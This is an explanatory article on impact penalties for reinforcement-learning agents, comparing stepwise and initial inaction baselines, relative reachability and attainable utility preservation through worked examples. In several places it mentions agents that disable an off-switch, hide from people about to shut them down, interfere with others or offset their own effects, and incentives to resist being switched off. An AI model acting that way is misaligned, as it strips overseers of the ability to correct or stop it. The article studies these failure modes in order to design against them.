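# Stepwise inaction baselines and their dependence on the agent's own future policy

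## What is an impact penalty, and why does it imagine the agent pausing?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world around it. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties to guard against side effects, which are changes the agent makes but does not need for its task. Any such penalty must compare the actual world with something. Several of the best-known proposals compare it with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing for a single time step, which researchers call the stepwise inaction baseline.

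### Agents, rewards and values

The proposals come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score called the reward. At each time step, the environment is in some state, which includes everything relevant, such as where the robot and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The probability of moving to each new state depends only on the current state and the action. This setup is called a Markov decision process.

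A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The most important action here is the no-op, written ∅, which means doing nothing for one time step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

The agent maximises its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten points two steps away are worth 8.1 points now. The value of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from that state onwards, and a value function gives this number for every state. A state's value depends on the policy the agent follows from there, so the same state may be worth a great deal if the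 agent goes on to act well and nothing if it stands still for ever. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state, and a state's "optimal value" is its value under such a policy.

### Why subtract anything

A reward function covers only what its designer thought of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The reward doesn't take the vase into account, so if the straight line is quickest, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every object the robot should leave alone. The paper also suggests that unplanned changes will do harm on average, because the present state of a room or an office may already reflect what people want. A general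 penalty on change therefore seems a sensible substitute for a long list of specific ones.

A flat prohibition would go too far. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, and an agent that may never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette. This is the example with which Krakovna and colleagues argue for a subtraction instead of a hard constraint. At every step the agent receives

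task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state).

An impact penalty compares the actual state with an imagined one, called the baseline. The deviation measure d turns the difference between them into a number, and the penalty weight λ (μ or β in some papers) sets how much that number counts against the task reward. Walking round the vase takes only a little extra time, so a moderate penalty is enough to make the detour worthwhile. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but a large task reward outweighs the penalty for breaking them.

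In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) fit most published proposals into this form. They also point out that λ is hard to set, because the penalty protects little if λ is too low and the agent cannot do its job if it is too high. Even if a designer starts with a high λ and lowers it until the agent becomes useful, a fixed step size may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing damage.

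### From "never switched on" to lost options

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives an early version of the formula, writing the agent's objective as U = u − μR, where u is the goal and R is the penalty for impact. It puts an upper bound on u so that no gain on the task can outweigh unlimited disruption. The baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine the start signal crossing a patch of unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it.

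Deviation is then hard to measure, because everything the AI does physically alters the whole future, if only by shifting atoms. The paper suggests, among other options, describing the world by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and requiring that the probabilities of their values hardly depend on whether the AI is running. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna credited the paper with introducing the comparison to inaction, while describing its treatment of impact as more philosophical than her own.

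Her group's measure, relative reachability, compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state from the actual state and from the baseline, then averages the losses in reachability. Breaking one vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred puts far more states out of reach, so the penalty grows with the damage. A simple test of reversibility would not distinguish the two cases.

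*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalised this to attainable utility preservation (AUP). In place of single states, AUP uses auxiliary goals, which are reward functions other than the task that serve only to measure which options the agent keeps. It penalises gains in the agent's ability to pursue these goals as well as losses, because gains can also be harmful. For example, an agent that hides from the people who are about to shut it down loses no ability and gains some, but its designers can no longer correct it.

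Work on impact penalties continues. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and replaces the fixed λ with online calibration. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes penalizing deviations from a baseline, often inaction, as the typical approach to side effects.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, so the penalty compares the world now with the world when the agent began. This works if nothing but the agent changes the world. Otherwise the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant to show the problem. A dish of sushi moves one square along a conveyor belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square elsewhere, and it can get there equally fast whether or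 not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way. Once the person eats the sushi, every state containing that dish becomes unreachable, and the agent's penalty rises. Knocking the dish off the belt keeps those states reachable, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to stop the person from eating.

Researchers call this interference. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later gave a precise definition, under which an agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy scores better than the default of doing nothing when the task reward is set to zero. The definition removes the task reward because an agent without a task should have no reason to rearrange things.

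The initial inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the meal creates no difference between the actual state and the baseline, and the agent receives no penalty for it.

This baseline creates a different problem when the task is to change what would have happened. Suppose the belt carries a vase instead of sushi, the vase will smash if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. In the imagined world, where the agent never moved, the vase breaks, so the agent receives a penalty for every step that the real vase survives. If the rescue earns 5 points once, the penalty is 0.1 points per step, and 15 steps remain, then leaving the vase safe leads to a total penalty of 1.5 points. Putting it back on the belt,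 where it breaks two steps later, reduces the penalty to 0.2, and the agent keeps the 5 points in both cases. The best policy is therefore to save the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing its own earlier effects to return to the baseline in this way is called offsetting.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It is the state that would hold had the agent done nothing instead of its last action, so the imagined world shares the agent's history up to the previous step and differs in a single choice. Taking the vase off the belt incurs a penalty once, at the same step at which the reward arrives. At the next step, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is already off the belt. Doing nothing leaves it there, so there is no continuing penalty that the agent could escape by breaking it. The agent also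 has no reason to interfere with the sushi, since the belt moves and the person eats whether or not the agent pauses. An agent that takes the no-op incurs no penalty, because the two states are then the same. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline because it penalises no single action twice and does not penalise inaction. Turner and colleagues also chose it because other agents, including people, respond to what the agent does, and a baseline that restarts at every step takes those responses as given.

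The imagined pause is a point of comparison, and actually pausing may be a bad idea. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in the 2020 paper that the baseline represents what happens by default and is meant to filter out outcomes that the agent did not cause. But the default can itself be harmful. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that a robot carrying a heavy box is far from passive if it suddenly stops. On a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing, so a driving agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The baseline also discourages useful kinds of undoing, such as closing a door that the agent had to open on its way out. Krakovna told AXRP that for this reason she no longer considered the baseline the right choice, though she had no finished replacement.

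### Why one step is too short

Restarting the comparison at every step creates its own problem. For example, a robot at the top of a tall building might let go of a vase and then do nothing.

| Step | Actual state | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | vase in the air, whole | vase in the gripper, whole |
| 2 | vase in the air, whole | vase in the air, whole |
| 3 | vase in pieces | vase in pieces |

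At step 1 the two states differ, but the vase is intact in both. By step 2 the imagined pause begins with the vase already falling, and from then on the columns match, with the vase breaking in both worlds at the same time. A deviation measure based only on whether the vase is whole is zero at every step.

Measures that count options do somewhat better, because they count a vase that nobody can catch as a lost option as soon as it leaves the gripper. But they can also underestimate an action's effect, as Turner and colleagues illustrate with an off-switch. The agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch before then, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth one point per step. Disabling the switch at the first step changes the value of this goal by only 1 compared with pausing, because the valuation assumes that after the pause the agent pursues the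 goal optimally, by disabling the switch at the second step. If the comparison were with an agent that really does get shut down, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the discount factor of 0.996 that they use in their experiments.

The designer can fix this by comparing where the actual and baseline states lead, using a rollout from each. A rollout is a simulated continuation from a given state under a stated policy. In the rollout from the state where the robot has just let go, the vase falls and shatters, while in the rollout from the state where the robot paused, it is still in the gripper two steps later. The comparison now detects the breakage at step 1, so the penalty falls on the action that caused it. In the off-switch example, if the simulation runs past the deadline with the agent inactive, the agent ends up on in one branch and off in the other, and the comparison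 captures the full loss.

This requires a model that can predict what the environment will do. In their review of the field in *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) observe that it also requires simulating enough steps, because harm that occurs after the simulation stops isn't counted.

The rollout also requires a choice about what the agent does after the pause, which both examples have so far assumed without argument. The robot with the vase in its gripper stood still for the whole rollout, whereas a real robot would pause for one step and then continue what it was doing. Lindner and colleagues point out that the result depends on the policy the agent follows inside the rollout, called the continuation policy, and that the right choice is not obvious. Suppose the simulated robot returns to its own policy after the pause, and that policy is to drop the vase. It then drops the vase one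 step later, so the vase breaks in both rollouts and the penalty for dropping it almost disappears. If its policy were instead to hold on, the same action in the same state would incur the full penalty. The size of the penalty would therefore depend on the policy that the penalty is supposed to shape.

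## Whose policy acts after the pause in the published definitions?

In the published definitions of relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP), the simulated agent keeps doing nothing after the one-step pause, and each future option is then valued by what the best possible policy could achieve with it. The agent's own policy appears in neither step, so neither penalty depends on the policy it is supposed to shape. Summaries of the two methods often have the simulated agent return to its own policy after the pause instead.

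### Three choices in every penalty

The designer of such a penalty chooses a pause action, a continuation policy and a valuation policy. The pause action is what the simulated agent does instead of the real action. The continuation policy determines what the simulated agent does from then on, in the rollouts from both the actual state and the baseline state. The deviation measure uses the valuation policy to value future options, since a state has a value only under some policy.

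The continuation policy and the valuation policy are easy to confuse because both concern what happens after the pause. Suppose a robot has put a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase will fall off the end in two steps unless the robot lifts it off first. Under a valuation policy that aims to keep the vase whole, the robot has lost nothing yet, because that policy would lift the vase off. Under a continuation policy of doing nothing, the vase breaks, and no valuation policy can restore it afterward. A penalty with rollouts uses the continuation policy to simulate future states and the valuation policy to determine what the agent could still achieve from some or all of them.

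### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps that π takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γᵣ is a discount factor used only for reachability. If γᵣ = 0.9, a state three steps away has reachability 0.9³ = 0.729. A state that the agent can never reach has reachability 0, and every state has reachability 1 from itself. If γᵣ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever getting to y.

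Because this formula takes a maximum, the valuation policy for each target state is the one that best reaches that state. A world with a thousand states therefore involves up to a thousand valuation policies, and the agent need not follow any of them.

The deviation measure is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states:

d(actual; baseline) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0).

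The "max(…, 0)" truncates each difference, so a state that becomes easier to reach counts as zero and cannot cancel out a loss elsewhere.

As an example, take a robot in a house where nothing changes except which room the robot is in. Ordinary doors connect the hall to the kitchen and the kitchen to the pantry. A one-way door leads from the hall down to the cellar, which has no way out. With γᵣ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

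| Target room | From the hall | From the kitchen | From the cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Pantry | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cellar | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

If the robot goes from the hall to the cellar, the baseline state is the hall, because the robot would still be there if it had paused. It loses 1 for the hall, 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.81 for the pantry, and its gain for the cellar counts as zero. The penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 2.71/4, or about 0.68. The penalty for going to the kitchen is only (0.1 + 0.09)/4, or about 0.05, because the robot can easily come back. Neither penalty depends on the robot's task or on where it plans to go next.

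Rollouts make no difference in this house, since nothing moves unless the robot does. On the conveyor belt they matter. There, Krakovna and colleagues replace each reachability with a "rollout value":

RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ V(Iᵏ(s)), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

V(s) is the reachability of one target state from s. I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent takes the no-op, and Iᵏ(s) is the state after k no-ops in a row. In an environment with chance events, the inaction rollout is a random sequence of states. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so RV is a weighted average of V along the rollout, with later steps weighted less.

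Suppose the robot has just put the vase on the belt, the target is a state in which the vase is whole, and, for simplicity, γᵣ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Along the rollout from the actual state, V is 1 now and at the next step, then 0 once the vase is in pieces, so the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. In the baseline the vase stays in the gripper and the rollout value is 1, so the loss for this target is 0.81. Without rollouts the loss would be zero, because the robot could still lift the vase off. With rollouts, the loss is 0.81 even if the robot plans to lift the vase off at the next step, because the simulated robot never lifts anything.

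The paper also gives a recursive form for deterministic environments, but a misplaced bracket in the printed formula multiplies the later terms by 1 − γ too many times. The form that agrees with the sum is RV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s) + γRV(I(s)).

### Attainable utility preservation

For each auxiliary goal i in AUP, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total reward for that goal if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy for goal i. Turner and colleagues define

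PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and give the agent the reward

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the task reward and SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals after a pause. Dividing by the scale means that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter, since doubling them all doubles both the penalty and the scale. The designer can instead use the penalty for some mild action as the scale.

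In the house, suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step spent in the kitchen, and γ = 0.9. From the hall, going straight to the kitchen is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points, and going to the cellar is worth nothing. Pausing is worth 8.1 points, because an agent following the best policy for this goal walks to the kitchen immediately after the pause and arrives one step late. The penalty is 8.1 for entering the cellar and 0.9 for entering the kitchen, or 1 and about 0.11 after scaling.

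This one-step version has no separate continuation policy. As soon as the pause ends, the robot follows the valuation policy, which is the policy for the auxiliary goal. The figure of 8.1 is therefore calculated for a robot that goes to the kitchen. If the robot instead followed its own policy and its real task were in the cellar, it would go there straight after the pause, and the kitchen goal would be worth nothing in either case.

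The same feature explains why the one-step version penalizes disabling an off-switch only lightly. Turner and colleagues therefore use a multi-step version for their planning agents. It compares the auxiliary values at the end of two rollouts to step 9, one that takes action a followed by no-ops and one that takes only no-ops. Here the continuation policy is inaction, and the valuation policy applies only from the end of the rollout.

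The two methods differ in how they use the rollout. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, comparing the branches at a single time step is simple but misses effects that appear later, whereas their weighted average covers every step. Otherwise the two deviation measures have the same structure:

d = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(actual)).

In relative reachability, x runs over states and f counts only losses. In AUP, x runs over auxiliary goals and f takes the absolute value, so it counts gains too. The weight wₓ is one divided by the number of states or goals. When Krakovna and colleagues restate AUP in this form, they write Vₓ with an explicit maximum over policies, so both papers use optimal valuation.

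Turner's thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes this choice explicit by writing the Q-functions as Q*, the usual notation for optimal values. It also proves a bound that depends on this choice. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another and back with certainty, and the longer of the two journeys takes k steps. For any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal values of the two states then differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). This holds because the best policy could always make the journey first and then act optimally from the other state, losing only the reward it would have collected on the way. For the hall and the kitchen, the bound is 1 point out of a possible 10, and the kitchen goal reaches it exactly, with a value of 10 in the kitchen and 9 in the hall. This is why AUP penalizes actions only slightly when the agent can easily reverse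 them. Values under the agent's own policy have no such bound, because the agent might never go back.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still uses the one-step form, with a separately learned Q-function for each of several randomly generated rewards.

### Two definitions from 2018

Turner's original 2018 version of AUP scored whole plans. Instead of a short list of auxiliary goals, it used every computable utility function over the agent's history of actions and observations, with more weight on simpler functions. For each action in the plan, the penalty compared following the plan through that action with stopping just before it. In both cases, the agent then did nothing for the remaining steps of the plan.

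For example, suppose the plan is to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. The penalty for opening the door compares "open, wait, wait" with "wait, wait, wait". The penalty for walking compares "open, walk, wait" with "open, wait, wait". The plan supplies only the steps before the comparison, and the agent does not resume it after the pause. Only the number of remaining steps matters, because it sets how long the simulated agent waits. At the end of the wait, each utility function's value is the highest that the agent could expect to achieve over a fixed number of further steps. This version therefore has the same continuation and valuation policies as the later multi-step one.

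*Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, a slightly earlier proposal from mid-2018 that aims to prevent interference, is an exception. For every step t, it takes the effects of following the agent's policy for t steps and then doing nothing, and removes those that would also occur if the agent had stopped one step sooner. In both cases the simulated agent stays inactive after stopping, as in the other methods. But the proposal then counts only the remaining effects that also appear when the agent carries out its full plan.

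This extra condition covers cases such as pushing a vase off a table and catching it. If the agent pushed the vase and then did nothing, the vase would break, so the comparison alone would penalize the push. The condition removes this penalty because under the full plan the agent catches the vase and nothing breaks. If the agent's policy were to push the vase and walk away, the same push in the same state would be penalized. The penalty therefore depends on the agent's future policy, even though the rollouts contain only no-ops. Neither relative reachability nor AUP has this condition.

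| Definition | Pause action | Continuation policy | Valuation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability with rollouts (Krakovna and colleagues) | no-op | no-op at every step | best policy for reaching each state |
| One-step AUP (Turner and colleagues) | no-op | none | best policy for each auxiliary goal |
| Multi-step AUP (Turner and colleagues) | no-op | no-op until step 9 | best policy for each auxiliary goal |
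| First version of AUP, 2018 | no-op | no-op until the plan ends | best policy for each utility function |
| *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* | no-op | no-op, but only effects that also occur under the full plan count | none, since it lists effects |

### A one-way chain of definitions

In AUP, each quantity depends only on those defined before it. The environment and the auxiliary goals determine the auxiliary values Qᵢ. These determine the penalty, which combines with the task reward to give R_AUP, and R_AUP determines the agent's optimal policy. Relative reachability follows the same order, with reachabilities in place of auxiliary values. In principle, a designer could compute every penalty before the agent has a policy.

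In practice the order is less obvious, because Turner and colleagues have one agent learn the auxiliary values and how to maximise R_AUP at the same time. As the agent's estimates of the auxiliary values change, so does the reward. Turner and colleagues prove that the process still converges.

The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with an estimate for every state and action. Suppose action a takes the agent from state s to state s′. The estimate Qᵢ(s, a) then moves part of the way towards

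Rᵢ(s, a) + γ × max over a′ of Qᵢ(s′, a′).

The agent keeps one such table for each auxiliary goal and another for R_AUP, and updates them all by this rule. The maximum for goal i uses the best next action according to that goal's own table, whatever the agent does next. An agent on its way to the cellar can therefore learn how valuable the hall is for the goal of being in the kitchen.

The theorem assumes finitely many states, actions and auxiliary goals, a discount factor below 1, and a scale that stays positive and converges. It also needs two standard Q-learning conditions. The agent must keep trying every action in every state while increasingly choosing the actions it estimates to be best. The learning rates must have an infinite sum, so that early errors disappear, and a finite sum of squares, so that the updates shrink. The proof has three steps.

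1. Each auxiliary table converges to the optimal values for its goal, by the classic result for Q-learning. The penalty uses two entries from each table. If there are n auxiliary goals and every entry is within ε/2n of its limit, the whole penalty is within ε of its limit, so the penalty converges.
2. The scale also converges, and its limit is above zero, so the ratio of penalty to scale converges. Therefore R_AUP converges.
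3. Once R_AUP is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of its limit, this error can change the value of any action by at most ε/2, because an error of δ at every step adds up to at most δ/(1 − γ). Q-learning eventually gets within another ε/2 of the right values for the current reward. The final estimates are then within ε of their limit, for any ε.

The agent's policy matters only for the exploration condition. It affects how quickly the tables fill up, but not the values they converge to. If Qᵢ meant the value of goal i under the agent's own policy, the first step would fail, because the auxiliary values could converge only after the policy had, and the policy converges only at the end of the third step.

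Turner and colleagues prove the theorem for the one-step penalty. The argument also applies to the multi-step version if the agent has a fixed model of the environment, since the rollouts only change which states' values go into the formula. In later experiments, Turner used the same order in training, first training the auxiliary Q-function and then holding it fixed while the agent learned to maximise R_AUP.

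### Where the agent's policy does matter

The agent's policy does determine where each comparison starts. Lindner and colleagues write the baseline as b(s₀, sₜ₋₁, t), so it can depend on the initial state and the time, or on the state just before the last action. The stepwise baseline uses the state before the last action, which the agent reached through its earlier choices. The robot's next comparison starts from the kitchen if it walks there from the hall, or from the cellar if it takes the one-way door.

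This dependence causes no circularity, because the penalty for each move is the same under every policy. With relative reachability, the penalty is always about 0.05 for moving from the hall to the kitchen, about 0.68 from the hall to the cellar, and about 0.07 from the kitchen to the pantry. The policy only determines which of these penalties the robot incurs. The task reward depends on the policy in the same way, since a robot that never enters a room never collects the reward there.

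Because the penalty is a fixed function of state and action, subtracting it from the task reward gives another ordinary Markov decision process that differs only in its reward, as Turner and colleagues note for R_AUP. Any such process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has an optimal policy, which standard algorithms can find. There is therefore no need to search for a policy that is optimal under a penalty computed from that same policy.

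The same would be true if the simulated agent followed some other fixed policy instead of doing nothing, because that policy would not change when the agent's own policy does. For the car on the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline that follows the road, though they note that such a policy is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues mention policies that experts have designed to be safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related proposal by Kosoy, in which the point of comparison is an agent that always delegates to a human.

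The dependence on the branching state probably explains some of the confusion about these methods. Krakovna and colleagues describe the stepwise baseline as following the agent's policy for the first t − 1 steps and then taking the no-op at step t. The rollouts that follow contain only no-ops, though a quick reader could conclude that the agent's policy also runs after the pause. Turner's thesis adds to the confusion by describing AUP in one place as penalising changes in the agent's "on-policy value". The same chapter uses that term for the value of following a given policy, but its penalty formula uses optimal values. Lindner and colleagues correctly describe the rollouts in AUP as inaction, and they mention the agent's current policy only as an alternative for future work.

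## Why let the agent's own policy act after the pause?

Doing nothing forever is often a poor prediction of what an agent will do next. An inaction rollout ends in a fall if it begins mid-jump, or in a crash if it begins in a moving car. The agent is then penalized for accidents it would have avoided, and penalized very little for damage that the imagined accident would have done anyway. Several researchers have therefore proposed other continuation policies. The agent's own policy is the obvious candidate, but it corrects only some of these errors and makes the penalty depend on the policy being trained.

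### Jumps, bends and spilled coffee

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the inaction rollout, the agent cannot act after takeoff, so it cannot prepare to land. The jump therefore gets the same penalty as a fall, however reliably the agent lands in practice.

Let γ = 0.9, and let each state have a value of 1 while the robot is undamaged and 0 once it is broken. In the weighted average that relative reachability uses, a robot that stays intact for the first n states of a rollout and is then broken has a value of 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The jumping robot is intact in the air and broken one step later, so its rollout value is 0.1. If it had paused on the ground, the value would be 1. The deviation is therefore 0.9, close to the deviation of 1 it would get by smashing itself on purpose.

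On a winding road, the same error recurs at every bend. Suppose a car will leave the road in two steps if the driving agent does nothing. If the agent turns the wheel and then does nothing, the car reaches the next bend and leaves the road in five steps. Both rollouts end in a wreck, with values of 0.19 and 0.41 respectively. AUP penalizes gains in value as well as losses, so steering adds a penalty of 0.22, and does so again at the next bend. After fifty bends the total penalty is 11, even though nothing went wrong on the drive.

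Counting only losses doesn't fully solve this. Relative reachability averages over all states, including those in which the car is wrecked in the first ditch. If the agent steers past that ditch, its rollout ends in the second one, from which it can no longer reach those states, so the measure penalizes the agent for losing them.

The crash also hides real damage, such as the spilled coffee in the example from Krakovna and colleagues. In a parked car, knocking over a full cup would give a loss of 1. On the road, the car in the baseline rollout crashes after two steps and the coffee spills anyway, so the loss is only 0.19. Multi-step AUP compares only the final states of the two rollouts, and the cup is empty in both, so the loss is zero. With these numbers, the agent is penalized more for taking a bend than for spilling the coffee, and since λ multiplies both penalties, no choice of λ can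 reverse that.

The initial inaction baseline isn't necessarily safer. Doing nothing is harmless if the agent starts in a parked car, but Lindner and colleagues note that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving.

### The red light

In the examples so far, the rollout predicts an accident that won't happen. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a case in which the accident is a real danger and the penalty still gives the agent no reason to prevent it. A car must drive along a straight road from A to B, where the agent gets its reward. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed without further action. The table adds a rollout value for the pedestrian's safety, with γ = 0.9 as before.

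| State | Situation | Result of a no-op | Rollout value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | stationary at A | stays at s₀ | 1 |
| s₁ | moving towards a red light, pedestrian crossing | s₂ | 0.1 |
| s₂ | past the light, pedestrian hit | s₃ | 0 |
| s₃ | further along the road, pedestrian hit | no change for the pedestrian | 0 |
| s₄ | stopped at the light | stays at s₄ | 1 |
| s₅ | moving again, pedestrian safe | continues to B | 1 |

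When the agent accelerates at s₀, the actual state is s₁ and the baseline state is s₀, so it receives a penalty of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for a collision that is still one step away. If it then drives on, which is the no-op at s₁, the actual and baseline states are both s₂ and the penalty is zero. If it brakes instead, it reaches s₄, where the pedestrian is safe, while the baseline state is still s₂. Braking adds no penalty if the deviation measure counts only losses, and a further penalty of 1 if it also counts gains. Moving off again from s₄ to s₅ does not affect the pedestrian.

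The agent therefore incurs a penalty of 0.9 at the start whether or not it later stops at the light. Stopping can only add to the penalty, and it also takes longer. Adjusting λ doesn't help. If λ is high, the car stays at A, and if λ is low enough for the car to set off, running the light is better than stopping. The same problem arises with a front door that the agent must open on its way out.

The initial inaction baseline handles this case correctly because it keeps comparing the car's progress with s₀, where the pedestrian is unhurt. The agent therefore receives a penalty at every step after a collision, and it avoids all these penalties by stopping.

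### The agent's current policy

Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the agent's current policy continue the rollout after its action, while the baseline branch stays inactive. They do so in a single sentence, without a formula or an experiment. A designer could also use the agent's policy on both branches, or a fixed, competent default policy on both. The table gives the penalty for each design before it is multiplied by λ. The penalties use absolute differences, and the red-light rows show discounted totals for the journey. The default policy in the last column lands its jumps, keeps to the road and stops at red lights. It also replaces the no-op during the pause.

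| | Inaction on both branches | Own policy after the action, inaction in the baseline | Own policy on both branches | Competent default on both branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping, then landing | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering round one bend | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Spilling the coffee at a bend | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Driving through the red light | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Stopping at the red light | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

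Lindner and colleagues' version solves the problem they raised, since the simulated agent now lands. At the red light, an agent that is going to stop is no longer penalised for accelerating. But the car still runs the pedestrian over in the baseline branch, so braking still counts as a large change. The two policies get the same penalty, so the agent prefers the quicker journey. A deviation measure that counts only losses would break the tie in favour of stopping. On the winding road, this version makes matters worse, because it compares a car that stays on the road indefinitely with one that is about to crash.

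Letting the agent's own policy act after the pause also penalizes the agent for its whole plan at every step. Suppose the policy is to break a vase with its nth action. From the first action onwards, the vase ends up broken in the actual branch and whole in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at each step until the vase breaks, even when it takes the no-op. The discounted total is n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1 if the agent breaks the vase with its first action and 2.43 if it does so with its third. An agent that is going to break the vase anyway therefore has a reason to do it sooner. An inaction rollout would penalize only the action that breaks the vase.

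Using the agent's policy on both branches avoids this, and the penalty for taking the no-op is again zero. The penalty on the bends is also zero if the car can recover from a one-step pause. But the comparison now measures only the effect of a short delay, as with the robot that was going to drop its vase anyway. For an agent that intends to drive through the light, the penalty for hitting the pedestrian falls to 0.09. The penalty of 0.1 for the coffee likewise assumes an agent that will spill it at the next opportunity. A careful agent that knocked the cup over once, against its own policy, would receive the full penalty of 1.

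Both versions make the penalty depend on the policy being trained. In the version that Lindner and colleagues suggest, the penalty for accelerating from s₀ is 0 or 0.9, depending on what the agent will do at s₁. The designer cannot compute the penalty before the agent has a policy, and a policy that is optimal under the current penalty may change the penalty once the agent adopts it. A stable policy would have to be optimal under the penalty it generates.

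Both versions also require a better model of the environment. The model has to predict the result of every action the policy might take, whereas an inaction rollout only requires it to predict what follows a no-op in each state. Own-policy rollouts also go out of date whenever training changes the policy.

### One comparison at the start

Vika prefers to go back to the initial inaction baseline. One drawback is that its penalty depends on how many steps have passed as well as on the agent's state, so the problem is no longer a Markov decision process in the original states. To get around this, the post suggests either drawing a single baseline state at random from the inaction rollout that begins at s₀, or applying a single penalty at s₀ by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with an inaction rollout.

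A reader called Flo objected to the second idea, pointing out that people usually want the Markov property because standard learning algorithms rely on it, but this penalty depends on the agent's complete policy. Krakovna agreed that this is the usual reason and replied that the designer could sample the penalty instead of averaging over all possible rollouts. The designer would pick a random whole number N, run both policies for N steps and compare the two states they reach.

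Sampling makes the penalty cheaper to estimate, but its expected value still depends on the complete policy. How much this matters depends on the learning algorithm. Krakovna didn't specify how to choose N. If the probability of N = k is (1 − γ)γᵏ, then in a deterministic environment the expected penalty is

(1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ d(agent's state after k steps, inaction state after k steps).

Apart from the factor 1 − γ, this is the total discounted penalty that the agent would incur under the ordinary initial inaction baseline. Using it to rank complete policies is therefore no more circular than using the task reward, whose total also depends on everything the agent does. It ranks the policies correctly at the red light, where driving through incurs a penalty of 0.81 and stopping incurs none.

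If the designer passes this number to an algorithm such as Q-learning as an ordinary reward at s₀, no penalty applies when the algorithm chooses its action at s₁, so it learns to drive on. To avoid this, the algorithm must either compare whole policies or trace the penalty back to the simulated actions that caused it.

Krakovna acknowledged that this method needs a complete model of the environment and recommended the randomly drawn baseline state to designers who don't have one. That alternative needs only a model of the no-op and doesn't depend on the agent's policy, but it can bring back interference. If the drawn state comes from before the person in the restaurant eats the sushi, the agent receives a penalty once the sushi is gone, even if it has done nothing.

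Any return to the initial baseline also brings back offsetting, such as putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna would leave this to the task reward, by paying the agent in every state where the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects that follow the completed task.
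- Some tasks have no distinct state in which they are complete.
- An agent that goes on earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

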